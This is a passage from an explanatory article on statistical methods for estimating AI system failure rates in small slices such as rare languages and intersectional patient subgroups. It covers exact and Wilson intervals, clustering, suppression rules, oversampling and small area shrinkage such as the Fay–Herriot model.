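# Estimating how often an AI system fails for rare groups, languages and contexts when test data are few

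## The problem: low average failure rates and slices with few test cases

To test an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators usually run it on a set of cases, grade each result as right or wrong, and report the share it got wrong, called the failure rate. A trusted grade for one case, from a human or an answer key, is called a label. A single failure rate combines results from common and rare languages, large and small groups of users, and routine and odd requests. Many evaluators therefore also report separate rates for defined parts of a system's use, called slices, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation. But most slices are small, and an evaluator with thousands of labels overall may have only six from a particular slice. Survey statisticians faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because a survey large enough to describe a country may reach only a few people in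 any one district.

### Why an average hides a rare slice

The overall failure rate is a weighted average. If slice $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all cases and the system fails on a share $\theta_i$ of them, the overall rate is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i .$$

A language with 1% of the traffic can therefore add at most one point to the overall rate, even if the system fails in every conversation in that language. Real traffic contains many such languages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations in 95 languages that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. English accounted for 61.8% of them and Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reached 3%. People choose which conversations to share, so these figures are only a rough guide to actual use.

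Accuracy for some groups can be far below the average. *CIFA* (2026), a study of software that classifies faces, reports a model with 92.34% accuracy overall and 65.91% in its worst subgroup. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered ungrammatical one, using 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The largest base models from six families averaged about 98% in the seven languages with the most web text and about 65% in the 36 with the least, where guessing would score 50%. Their average over all 101 languages, each counted equally, was about 82%. Weighting the languages by traffic like that in *ShareChat* would have brought the average much closer to 98% without the models improving in any language.

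Such gaps also change quickly. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, the earliest models averaged around 0.33 on translation for languages with little text, while the best recent ones reach roughly 0.74. Average scores for well-supported languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85 over the same releases. An evaluator therefore cannot safely apply last year's figure for a rare language to this year's system, and needs new labels from the slices where labels are scarce.

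### How fast the cases run out

Slices shrink fastest when evaluators define them by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records of people with diabetes. The evaluation set has 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Two sexes, four age bands and four categories of race or ethnicity make 32 subgroups. These average 156 patients each, but 8 have fewer than 10 and nearly half have fewer than 25.

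Language model evaluations also have very few cases in some languages. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, sampled 600 chatbot conversations, which included only one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Chen and Jumelet's grammar test has 121,305 sentence pairs, but its Gujarati score is based on only 7 of them.

Speech recognition researchers face the same trade-off when they choose how finely to divide speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends groups as fine as the data allow, since a broad category such as "Asian" can mix speakers whom a system treats very differently. But each further division leaves fewer speakers per group. The paper estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in word error rate between two groups requires about 35 speakers in each. More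 recordings from the same few speakers help only up to a point, because the result still depends on who those speakers are.

Evaluators tend to exclude the smallest groups or merge them into a category called "other", as Herlihy and colleagues observe. Some rules require or permit exclusion. The National Center for Health Statistics' standard for its own reports is to suppress any percentage that is based on fewer than 30 people or has a 95% interval at least 30 points wide, according to *Reliability of Estimates*, its guide for users of a US health survey. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a rule on automated hiring tools, lets an auditor leave a category with under 2% of the data out of the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest one. The 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants in the rule's worked example, about 1.6% of the total, would qualify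 for exclusion. The auditor must still publish their number and selection rate and justify the omission.

Herron and colleagues accept merging groups that are too small to test into an "other" category, while granting that this erases the identities of the people in it. The failure rate for "other" is also an average over unlike groups, so it can hide a high failure rate in one of them, just as the overall rate can.

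### What the estimate is an estimate of

Before asking how accurate a failure rate is, an evaluator has to decide which cases it is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguish two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of test items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to failure rates. On a fixed set of $N_i$ cases from slice $i$, with $y_{ij}=1$ if the system fails on case $j$ and 0 if it does not, the rate is

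$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} y_{ij}.$$

An evaluator who grades all $N_i$ cases knows this number, apart from variation in the system's answers to the same question between runs. The rate on the wider population of similar cases is still uncertain because another set of items would have given another result, so intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes in an example on a benchmark of difficult science questions that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

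For a tiny slice, it matters a great deal whether the target is the failure rate on the test cases or on future cases. Once someone has graded the model's outputs for the six Hispanic women over 80, its failure rate on those six is known. But a hospital wants to know how often the model will fail for patients it has yet to treat, and six cases give little evidence of that.

A fixed set may also be large and mostly ungraded. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats all the conversations a deployed system handled in some period as the population, and estimates the failure rate for each slice from a random sample. The uncertainty in these estimates comes from which conversations were sampled. It does not cover later conversations, which may differ.

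### Twenty languages, two of them in doubt

A hypothetical assistant serves 20 languages. Its failure rate averages 5% across them, and the true rates have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 3 percentage points. The evaluator has 20 randomly chosen, graded conversations in each of two languages, L and M, with 3 failures in L and none in M. The direct estimate, which uses only a slice's own labels, is 15% for L and 0% for M. Neither estimate would meet the National Center for Health Statistics' standard for publication.

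Is the assistant really worse in L than in M? Suppose that it failed at exactly 5% in every language. Samples of 20 conversations would still contain three or more failures about 8% of the time and none about 36% of the time. Among 20 identical languages, then, one or two would be expected to look like L and about seven like M. Statisticians call the gap between an estimate $\hat\theta$ and the true rate $\theta$ the sampling error when it arises from the luck of the draw:

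$$\text{sampling error} = \hat\theta - \theta .$$

Nobody can compute it for L because the true rate is unknown, but an evaluator can study how an estimation method would behave over many samples.

One thing to ask of a method is whether it leans in a particular direction. Bias is the average error over all the samples that the evaluator might have drawn, with $E$ standing for that average:

$$\text{bias} = E[\hat\theta] - \theta .$$

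The share of failures in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, because overestimates and underestimates balance out across repeated samples. Grading only the conversations that drew complaints would bias the estimate upward.

Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. For a share of failures among $n$ independent random cases it has a simple form:

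$$\text{variance} = E\big[(\hat\theta - E[\hat\theta])^2\big] = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance and is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the rate. With a true rate of 5% and 20 conversations, it is 4.9 percentage points. The real differences among the languages are typically 3 points, so a ranking of the 20 languages by their raw scores would reflect luck more than quality. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many graded conversations. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 475 per language, or 9,500 in all.

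Mean squared error combines the two kinds of fault, as Herlihy and colleagues set out:

$$\text{mean squared error} = E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

By this formula, the direct estimate has a mean squared error of about 23 squared points, averaged over the 20 languages, all of it variance. Ignoring the labels and estimating 5% for every language would give no variance and a mean squared error of only 9 squared points, the square of the 3-point standard deviation. The constant estimate is better on this measure, but it is useless for finding a badly served language. If the true rate in L is 15%, it misses by 10 points, however many labels the evaluator collects.

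A single number conveys none of this uncertainty, so evaluators add an interval. The textbook 95% interval for a failure rate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}} .$$

For L, the interval runs from just below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate, to 31%. For M, it runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 20 conversations without a failure prove the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults on a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools. Some intervals extended beyond the possible range, and others had zero width.

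The way to judge an interval procedure is its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. If the interval runs from $a$ to $b$, a 95% procedure should satisfy

$$\Pr(a \le \theta \le b) = 0.95 .$$

The textbook formula's actual coverage is far below its nominal level here. With a true rate of 5% and 20 conversations, 36% of samples contain no failures. For those samples, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which misses the true rate, so actual coverage is only about 64%. Better formulas exist, but 20 conversations provide less information than 500 whichever formula is used.

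Of the two languages, M has the more misleading result, because a score of zero looks like good news. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how to audit clinical risk models, lists three explanations that would all produce the same finding of no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one.

### Few cases, rare failures, and test cases unlike deployment

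L and M suffer from a shortage of cases. Two other difficulties often accompany that shortage, and they call for different remedies.

A slice can have many cases and still be uninformative because the event of interest is rare. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. One subgroup, Black women whose insurance falls under "Other", has 106 patients, but only five of them died. The model caught two of those deaths, so its sensitivity, the share of deaths that it caught, is 40%. One more correct prediction would have made it 60%. Among 113 Black women with Medicare insurance, 18 died and the sensitivity is 94%. One side of this comparison therefore rests on only five patients. The same problem arises when the failure itself is rare. If an assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, an evaluator who grades 1,000 at random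 still has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Test cases may also differ from the cases the system handles in use, and collecting more labels in the same way does not fix this. Kawano and colleagues show this with chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected appeared about twice as often as the rest, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this kind of selection may make comparisons between subgroups invalid unless the evaluator states explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. Changes in the users or the system after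 testing can cause similar errors.

### Four views of what to do

Statisticians and AI evaluators have proposed four broad responses to a slice like L or M. The first is to judge each language only by its own labels, and to publish a wide interval or no figure where labels are few. The second is to borrow information from the other languages, which moves L's 15% partway toward the 5% average. The third is to have a cheap grader, such as another AI model, score every conversation, and to use the few trusted labels to correct that grader's errors. The fourth and most cautious is to assume the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, so that M's 20 clean conversations count only as weak evidence of safety.

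## First view: judge each slice only by its own data

To estimate the failure rate in language L, an evaluator can grade conversations in L and ignore the other 19 languages. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that the languages are alike. Even if speakers of L ask about things that rarely come up elsewhere, the estimate will still be right on average. It also stays the same when another language is added to the test or removed, which makes it easier to defend to L's speakers. With enough random cases from L, the estimate will come as close to L's true rate as anyone could want.

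### Random samples and their weights

These guarantees depend on how the evaluator chooses the cases. In a probability sample, every case has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. In the simplest version, every conversation in L has the same chance, and the share of failures in the sample estimates L's failure rate.

The chances need not be equal. Suppose that a slice has 1,000 conversations and that users complained about 100 of them. The evaluator expects most failures to be among the complaints, so she grades 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. She finds 20 failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw share, 21%, is far too high, because complaints make up half the sample and only a tenth of the slice. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics since 1952, corrects this by dividing each outcome $y_{ij}$ by that case's chance of selection $\pi_{ij}$:

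$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in S_i}\frac{y_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}},$$

where $N_i$ is the size of the slice and $S_i$ is the set of graded cases. A conversation with a complaint had a chance of 1/2, so it counts as 2. Any other had a chance of 1/18 and counts as 18. The estimate is (20 × 2 + 1 × 18)/1,000, or 5.8%. It is unbiased because a failure with chance $\pi$ adds $1/\pi$ when the sample includes it and nothing otherwise, which averages out to exactly 1. Pinterest monitors its traffic with an estimator of this kind, as Kawano and colleagues note. The price of unequal weights is that a few cases can dominate. Here the lone failure outside the complaints supplies 1.8 of the 5.8 points.

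If the chances of each response being sampled are unknown, we can't correct the sample by dividing by them. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, Kawano and colleagues oversampled rejected responses from PRISM, a collection of 68,371 responses that 1,500 participants had rated from 1 to 100. Participants gave the responses they chose an average rating of 81.7, and the ones they rejected 54.1. When the sample was 5% of all responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was about 0.03 in size. Yet the resulting bias was about as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey panel, and larger samples did not remove it.

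A failure rate behaves the same way. If failures are twice as likely as successes to reach a grader, a true rate of 5% will look like 9.5% however many cases the evaluator grades. With 20 cases, the interval is usually wide enough to include 5%, but with 2,000 it runs from about 8% to 11% and excludes it. So "more data always improves it" holds only for data from a sound sample. The PRISM researchers could have corrected the distortion with weights because they had set the selection rates themselves. An evaluator who receives conversations because somebody complained or flagged them usually doesn't know those rates and can't work them out from the graded cases.

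### Exact intervals for L and M

With a random sample in hand, the evaluator can compute an interval that needs no approximation. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval contains every failure rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For L's 3 failures in 20, the lower limit $a$ is the rate at which three or more failures would have a probability of just 2.5%, and the upper limit $b$ is the rate at which three or fewer would:

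$$\sum_{k=3}^{20}\binom{20}{k}a^k(1-a)^{20-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}b^k(1-b)^{20-k}=0.025 .$$

Solving these gives 3.2% and 37.9%. Whatever the true rate, the interval misses it on either side only when the count falls in a tail with probability at most 2.5%, so coverage is at least 95%.

M's case is simpler. If the true rate is $\theta$, then $n$ independent cases are all free of failures with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

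$$(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For M's 20 clean conversations the exact bound is 13.9%, and the rule of three gives 15%. (The two-sided interval runs from 0% to 16.8%, because it allows only 2.5% for an error on the upper side.) Solving for $n$ instead shows how many cases a given claim requires:

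| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, since a good system can fail the test by bad luck. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1% the chance is 74%, so an assistant ten times better than the standard would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

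The 13.9% bound is also valid only if the evaluator chose M before seeing the results. If she computes a 95% bound for each of 20 languages, she should expect about one to be too low, most likely for a language that happened to have no failures. One way to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula, which raises M's bound to 25.9%.

### Which interval to use

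The textbook interval has zero width for M because it estimates the variance from the failures in the sample, and M has none. A larger sample can have the same problem if failures are rarer. For example, 100 cases at a true failure rate of 1% are about as likely to contain no failures as 20 cases at 5%. The expected number of failures therefore matters more than the sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used pass rates from 2% to 98%, with more of them near the extremes. The textbook interval contained the true pass rate 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from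 the observed results, so if those include no failures, the new samples include none either. Its coverage with 15 cases was also only 69%.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, which never has zero width because it in effect adds about two failures and two successes to the data. In Arawjo's simulations, its average coverage was 95.3%. The exact interval averaged 97.6% and was about a tenth wider. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found both intervals sound but preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two failures and two successes to the data and then applies the textbook formula.

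For L, the choice of formula determines whether an evaluator can declare it worse than average. The Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%, which just excludes the 5% average of the 20 languages, while the exact interval includes it. The Wilson interval's coverage is accurate on average over many possible failure rates, but at a true rate of exactly 5% with 20 cases it is 92.5%, against 98.4% for the exact interval. Coverage can be even lower with smaller samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, describes Wilson coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs. But if an agent fails 6% of the time, the interval from three runs contains 6% only 83% of the time. The shorter Wilson intervals are a reasonable choice for a table of many slices. For a claim that one slice is safe, the exact interval is better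 despite being wider, because its coverage is guaranteed.

### Twenty conversations from four users

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent. But M's 20 conversations may have come from only four users, five from each, and a user whose dialect or subject gives the assistant trouble will tend to produce several failures. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between users. With $B$ conversations per user, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect, and dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size:

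$$\text{design effect} = 1+(B-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(B-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the 20 conversations give as much information as about 9 independent ones. M's upper bound then rises from 13.9% to about 28%. More conversations with the same four people would add little, since their total can never be equivalent to more than 4/0.3, or about 13, independent conversations.

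Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this arithmetic on real test results. GSM-Symbolic, a test set of school mathematics problems, contains many variants of each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The ordinary intervals hardly changed in width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where the repository explained only about 3% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

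An evaluator who wants to correct for clustering has to know $\rho$, which is hard to estimate from a few clusters. It can't be estimated at all from M's labels, because they contain no failures and so have no variance. Resampling whole repositories, a common remedy, gave intervals with 53% coverage when Qiu used two repositories and 0% when there was only one. Estimating $\rho$ beforehand from other questions or from earlier systems' results, and widening the intervals to match, brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. This is awkward for anyone who wants to judge a slice only by its own data, since the width of the interval then depends on data from outside the slice.

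Anglin recommends a second correction, for the number of people in the sample. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, it raised coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. With only four people, it would cut M's effective sample size from 9 to between 3 and 4.

### When to withhold a figure

Statistical agencies have long had to decide when an estimate is too unreliable to publish. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) applies the minimum of 30 people and the limit on interval width described earlier, and measures width with the Clopper–Pearson method. Language L would fail both tests, with 20 cases and an interval 35 points wide. M's interval is only 17 points wide, but M would fail because it has too few cases. For intervals between 5 and 30 points wide, NCHS also limits the width to 130% of the estimate, so it would withhold an estimate of 5% with an interval from 2% to 10%.

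For clustered survey samples, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which includes NCHS, uses an exact interval modified to account for the effective sample size in its report *Health, United States*. CDC says it doesn't use the textbook interval because that interval has poor coverage. In earlier years it judged estimates by their relative standard error, the standard error divided by the estimate, which is undefined for a slice like M because the estimate is zero.

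Other rules count events instead of people. State Cancer Profiles, a US government website, does not show rates based on fewer than 16 cases or deaths. The standard error of a count of 16 is about 4, or 25% of the count, so a 95% interval is about as wide as the rate. The rule also protects patients' privacy. An evaluator would need about 320 conversations to see 16 failures at a failure rate of 5%, and about 16,000 at 0.1%. A rule like this would have excluded the subgroup of 106 hospital patients with only five deaths, which meets a minimum of 30 people. NCHS's *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (2023) instead combines a minimum sample size with a limit on the relative width of the confidence interval.

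AI evaluators should be careful about copying rules that withhold a figure when there are too few events. Such a rule would hide a slice with no failures in 2,995 cases, even though that result is strong evidence that failures there are rare. Readers may also take a blank cell to mean that nothing is wrong, whereas "no failures in 20, so the rate could be as high as 14%" shows them how little the evaluator knows. The main reason to withhold a figure is that many readers will look at the estimate and ignore the interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 cases.

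### Collecting more labels where they are scarce

Supporters of direct estimates prefer to fill blank cells rather than leave them blank, usually by oversampling rare slices. Suppose that one language has 62% of the traffic, much like English in the *ShareChat* data, and 19 others have 2% each. The evaluator can collect 1,000 labels, and the failure rate is about 5% in every language. The table compares three ways to divide the labels. Each overall rate weights every language by its share of traffic.

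| Division of labels | Labels in the largest language | Labels in each rare language | Standard error, rare language | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 620 | 20 | 4.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Compromise | 240 | 40 | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The compromise doubles the labels in every rare language and reduces the precision of the overall rate by only 0.2 points. Equal division helps the rare languages only a little more and makes the overall rate much less certain. An evaluator who reports only the overall rate has no reason to choose a different allocation from the one in the first row, which may be why rare slices so often end up with 20 labels.

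The number of labels needed depends on the precision wanted. Anglin calculates that, with the Agresti–Coull interval, estimating a rate near 5% to within 5 percentage points takes 93 cases, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes 314. Only cases of the relevant kind count toward these totals. To estimate how often an assistant fails to refuse dangerous requests, when a quarter of the sampled requests are dangerous, the evaluator has to label four times as many requests.

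Evaluators can also decide where to sample as results come in. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a group of items once the group's interval is narrow enough, which frees effort for groups that are still uncertain. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 runs each, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early stopping is risky when the event is rare, because a short run of tests may have missed it. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width when deciding whether to stop. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. The tool pools information among the items in a group, so it is not a purely direct method. An evaluator who wants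 the guarantee of the exact interval should fix the number of cases in advance, because a lucky run without failures narrows the interval fastest and would end the test too soon.

### Are the intervals too wide to use?

An obvious objection to this view is that an interval from 3% to 38% is too wide to guide a decision. Larger studies have the same problem. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared how well two models predicted deaths in intensive care, using records of more than 250,000 admissions divided into 158 overlapping subgroups. The gap between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum in nine subgroups, and only one of those, patients with cardiac diagnoses, was large enough for an adequately powered test. The subgroup with the highest estimated vulnerability, cardiac patients aged 80 or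 over, was too small to support a conclusion.

A decision often does not require a precise estimate. If the developer has promised a failure rate below 2% in every language, L's 20 conversations are enough to show a breach, since the whole interval lies above 2%. If no language may launch until its upper bound is below 10%, M cannot launch yet, even though it had no failures. According to the table of sample sizes, nine more conversations without a failure would be enough. Assuming that M resembles the other languages could narrow its interval and allow an earlier launch, but the decision would then rest on that assumption.

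This answer works only where more cases exist. The diabetes records that Herlihy and colleagues analyzed contain six Hispanic women over 80. Even if a model made no errors on them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for this group would be 39%. Oversampling cannot help because all six are already in the sample. Until the hospital treats more such patients, any tighter estimate has to use evidence from other patients.

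## Second view: borrow information from other slices, as official statistics do

The hospital has records for six Hispanic women over 80, as well as for hundreds of other women over 80 and for younger Hispanic women. If a model's errors follow similar patterns across these groups, the results for the other women are evidence about the six. Small area estimation is the branch of survey statistics that uses such evidence. Its main tool is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate toward a value predicted from other slices. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. A shrunken estimate is usually closer to the truth than a direct one, but it is biased for any slice whose true error rate differs from the predicted rate.

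### Stein's result and 18 baseball players

Suppose that an analyst has one direct estimate $y_i$ for each of $k$ unknown values $\theta_i$, and that the sampling errors are independent and normally distributed with the same known variance $D$. It seems obvious that the best estimate of each value is its own $y_i$. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved otherwise. When there are three or more values, another rule has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Stein and Willard James published a simple rule of this kind in 1961. A common version, which needs at least four values, pulls every estimate toward the average $\bar y$ of all of them:

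$$\hat\theta_i = \bar y + \left(1-\frac{(k-3)D}{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}\right)(y_i-\bar y).$$

The rule works because sampling error makes the direct estimates more spread out than the true rates, so the highest estimates tend to be too high and the lowest too low. The fraction in the formula estimates how much of the spread comes from sampling error, and the rule moves each estimate that fraction of the way toward the average.

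Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produced a hit) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The rule gave 21% of the weight to the player's own average and 79% to the group's. On a scale that gives every player about the same sampling variance, shrinkage reduced total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken estimate was closer than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players.

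One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as a hard case because earlier seasons had shown him to be an exceptional hitter. He began the season at .400, the rule reduced this to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The shrunken average was therefore off by .056, slightly more than the raw average's .054.

The theorem guarantees a lower expected error only for the total across players, so Clemente's result is consistent with it. Efron and Morris report that with 18 players, the estimate for one unusual player can have an expected squared error up to 4.6 times that of his raw average.

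The theorem also doesn't require the values to resemble one another, or even to measure the same kind of thing. This is the puzzle behind Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, a popular account that Efron and Morris wrote in 1977. The size of the gain does depend on resemblance, however. As a share of the direct estimates' total squared error, the expected saving is at least

$$\frac{(k-3)^2}{k\left(k-3+\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2/D\right)}.$$

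In the example of 20 languages, the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the standard error is 4.9 points. If we treat the errors as normal, shrinkage is guaranteed to reduce total error by at least 59%. If the standard deviation of the true rates were four times the standard error, the guaranteed reduction would be only 4%. Shrinking unrelated estimates together therefore doesn't increase total error, but it usually reduces it very little.

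### The Fay–Herriot model

Every player in the baseball example had 45 at-bats, and the rule used no other information about them. Slices usually differ in sample size, and an evaluator often knows something relevant about each. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot extended the method to such cases to estimate incomes in small American communities. Their model is still one of the most widely used in the field. Das and Drechsler describe it in two levels in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026).

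The first level, the sampling model, describes how the direct estimate $y_i$ varies around the slice's true rate:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, D_i).$$

The second level, the linking model, describes how the true rates vary among slices:

$$\theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2).$$

Here $x_i$ is auxiliary data that is easy to get for every slice, such as the amount of web text in a language. The coefficients $\beta$ are the same for all slices. The term $v_i$ is the part of a slice's rate that the regression doesn't explain, and its variance $\sigma_v^2$ is the between-slice variance. The model assumes that all the $v_i$ come from one distribution, so nothing except $x_i$ gives a reason to expect one slice's rate to differ from another's. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and an outlying slice can violate it.

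The evaluator now has two pieces of evidence about $\theta_i$: the direct estimate, with variance $D_i$, and the regression's prediction, with variance $\sigma_v^2$. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{y_i/D_i + x_i^{\top}\beta/\sigma_v^2}{1/D_i + 1/\sigma_v^2} = g_i\,y_i + (1-g_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta, \qquad g_i = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + D_i}.$$

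The remaining variance is $g_i D_i$, which is always less than the direct estimate's variance $D_i$. A slice with many labels has a small $D_i$, so its weight $g_i$ is close to 1 and the result is almost the direct estimate, while a slice with few labels gets roughly the regression's prediction.

When sample sizes differ, shrinkage can change a ranking. Efron and Morris applied a closely related method to infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than expected for its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The city originally ranked second had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19% and it moved to first place.

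### Shrinking L and M

Language L had 3 failures in 20 conversations and M had none. Suppose for now that the evaluator has no auxiliary data but knows that the 20 languages average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The between-slice variance is then 9 squared points. At a failure rate of 5%, the sampling variance for 20 conversations is 0.05 × 0.95/20, or 23.75 squared points. The weight on a language's own data is

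$$g = \frac{9}{9+23.75} \approx 0.275,$$

and the estimate for L is 0.275 × 15% + 0.725 × 5%, or about 7.7%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.275 × 23.75, or 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 12.8%. The exact interval from L's own labels ran from 3.2% to 37.9%. M's estimate rises from 0% to about 3.6%.

A direct estimate would need about 73 labels to reach a standard error of 2.6 points at a rate of 5%. The other 19 languages therefore provide as much information about L as about 53 extra labels would, if L is a draw from the same distribution. If L's true rate were 15%, the estimate would average 7.7% over repeated samples of 20. More labels reduce this bias, and with 475 conversations from L, the weight on its own data would be 0.9.

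Auxiliary data change the value that L's estimate moves toward. Suppose failure rates are higher in languages with little web text, and L is one of them. If the regression predicts 9% for L, with a residual standard deviation of 2 points, L's estimate becomes about 9.5%. The regression removes most of the bias that would come from comparing L with English, but the estimate now depends on the regression being right for languages like L.

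### Whose sampling variance?

The calculation for L used the average failure rate of 5% to compute the sampling variance, not L's observed 15%. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, note that most area-level models treat sampling variances as known, although in practice analysts estimate them from the survey. If an evaluator estimated the variance from L's observed rate, it would be 0.15 × 0.85/20, or 63.75 squared points. L's weight would then drop to 0.12 and its estimate to about 6.2%.

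The lower figure is a mistake. L's estimated variance is high because L had more failures than average, so the method gives those failures less weight. M had no failures, so its estimated variance is zero, its weight is 1 and its estimate stays at 0%. Because the method lowers high rates but leaves rates of zero unchanged, its estimates are too low on average. If every language had a true rate of 5%, the estimates would average about 3.5%.

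The remedy is to compute the variance from a predicted rate instead of the observed one. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor*, a study published by Statistics Canada, does this for city unemployment rates. It smooths the sampling variances with a model based on each city's sample size and the share of its residents who receive employment insurance.

### Models of individual cases

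Fay–Herriot is an area-level model, which means that it uses one summary per slice. A unit-level model starts from the individual cases:

$$y_{ij} = x_{ij}^{\top}\beta + v_i + e_{ij},$$

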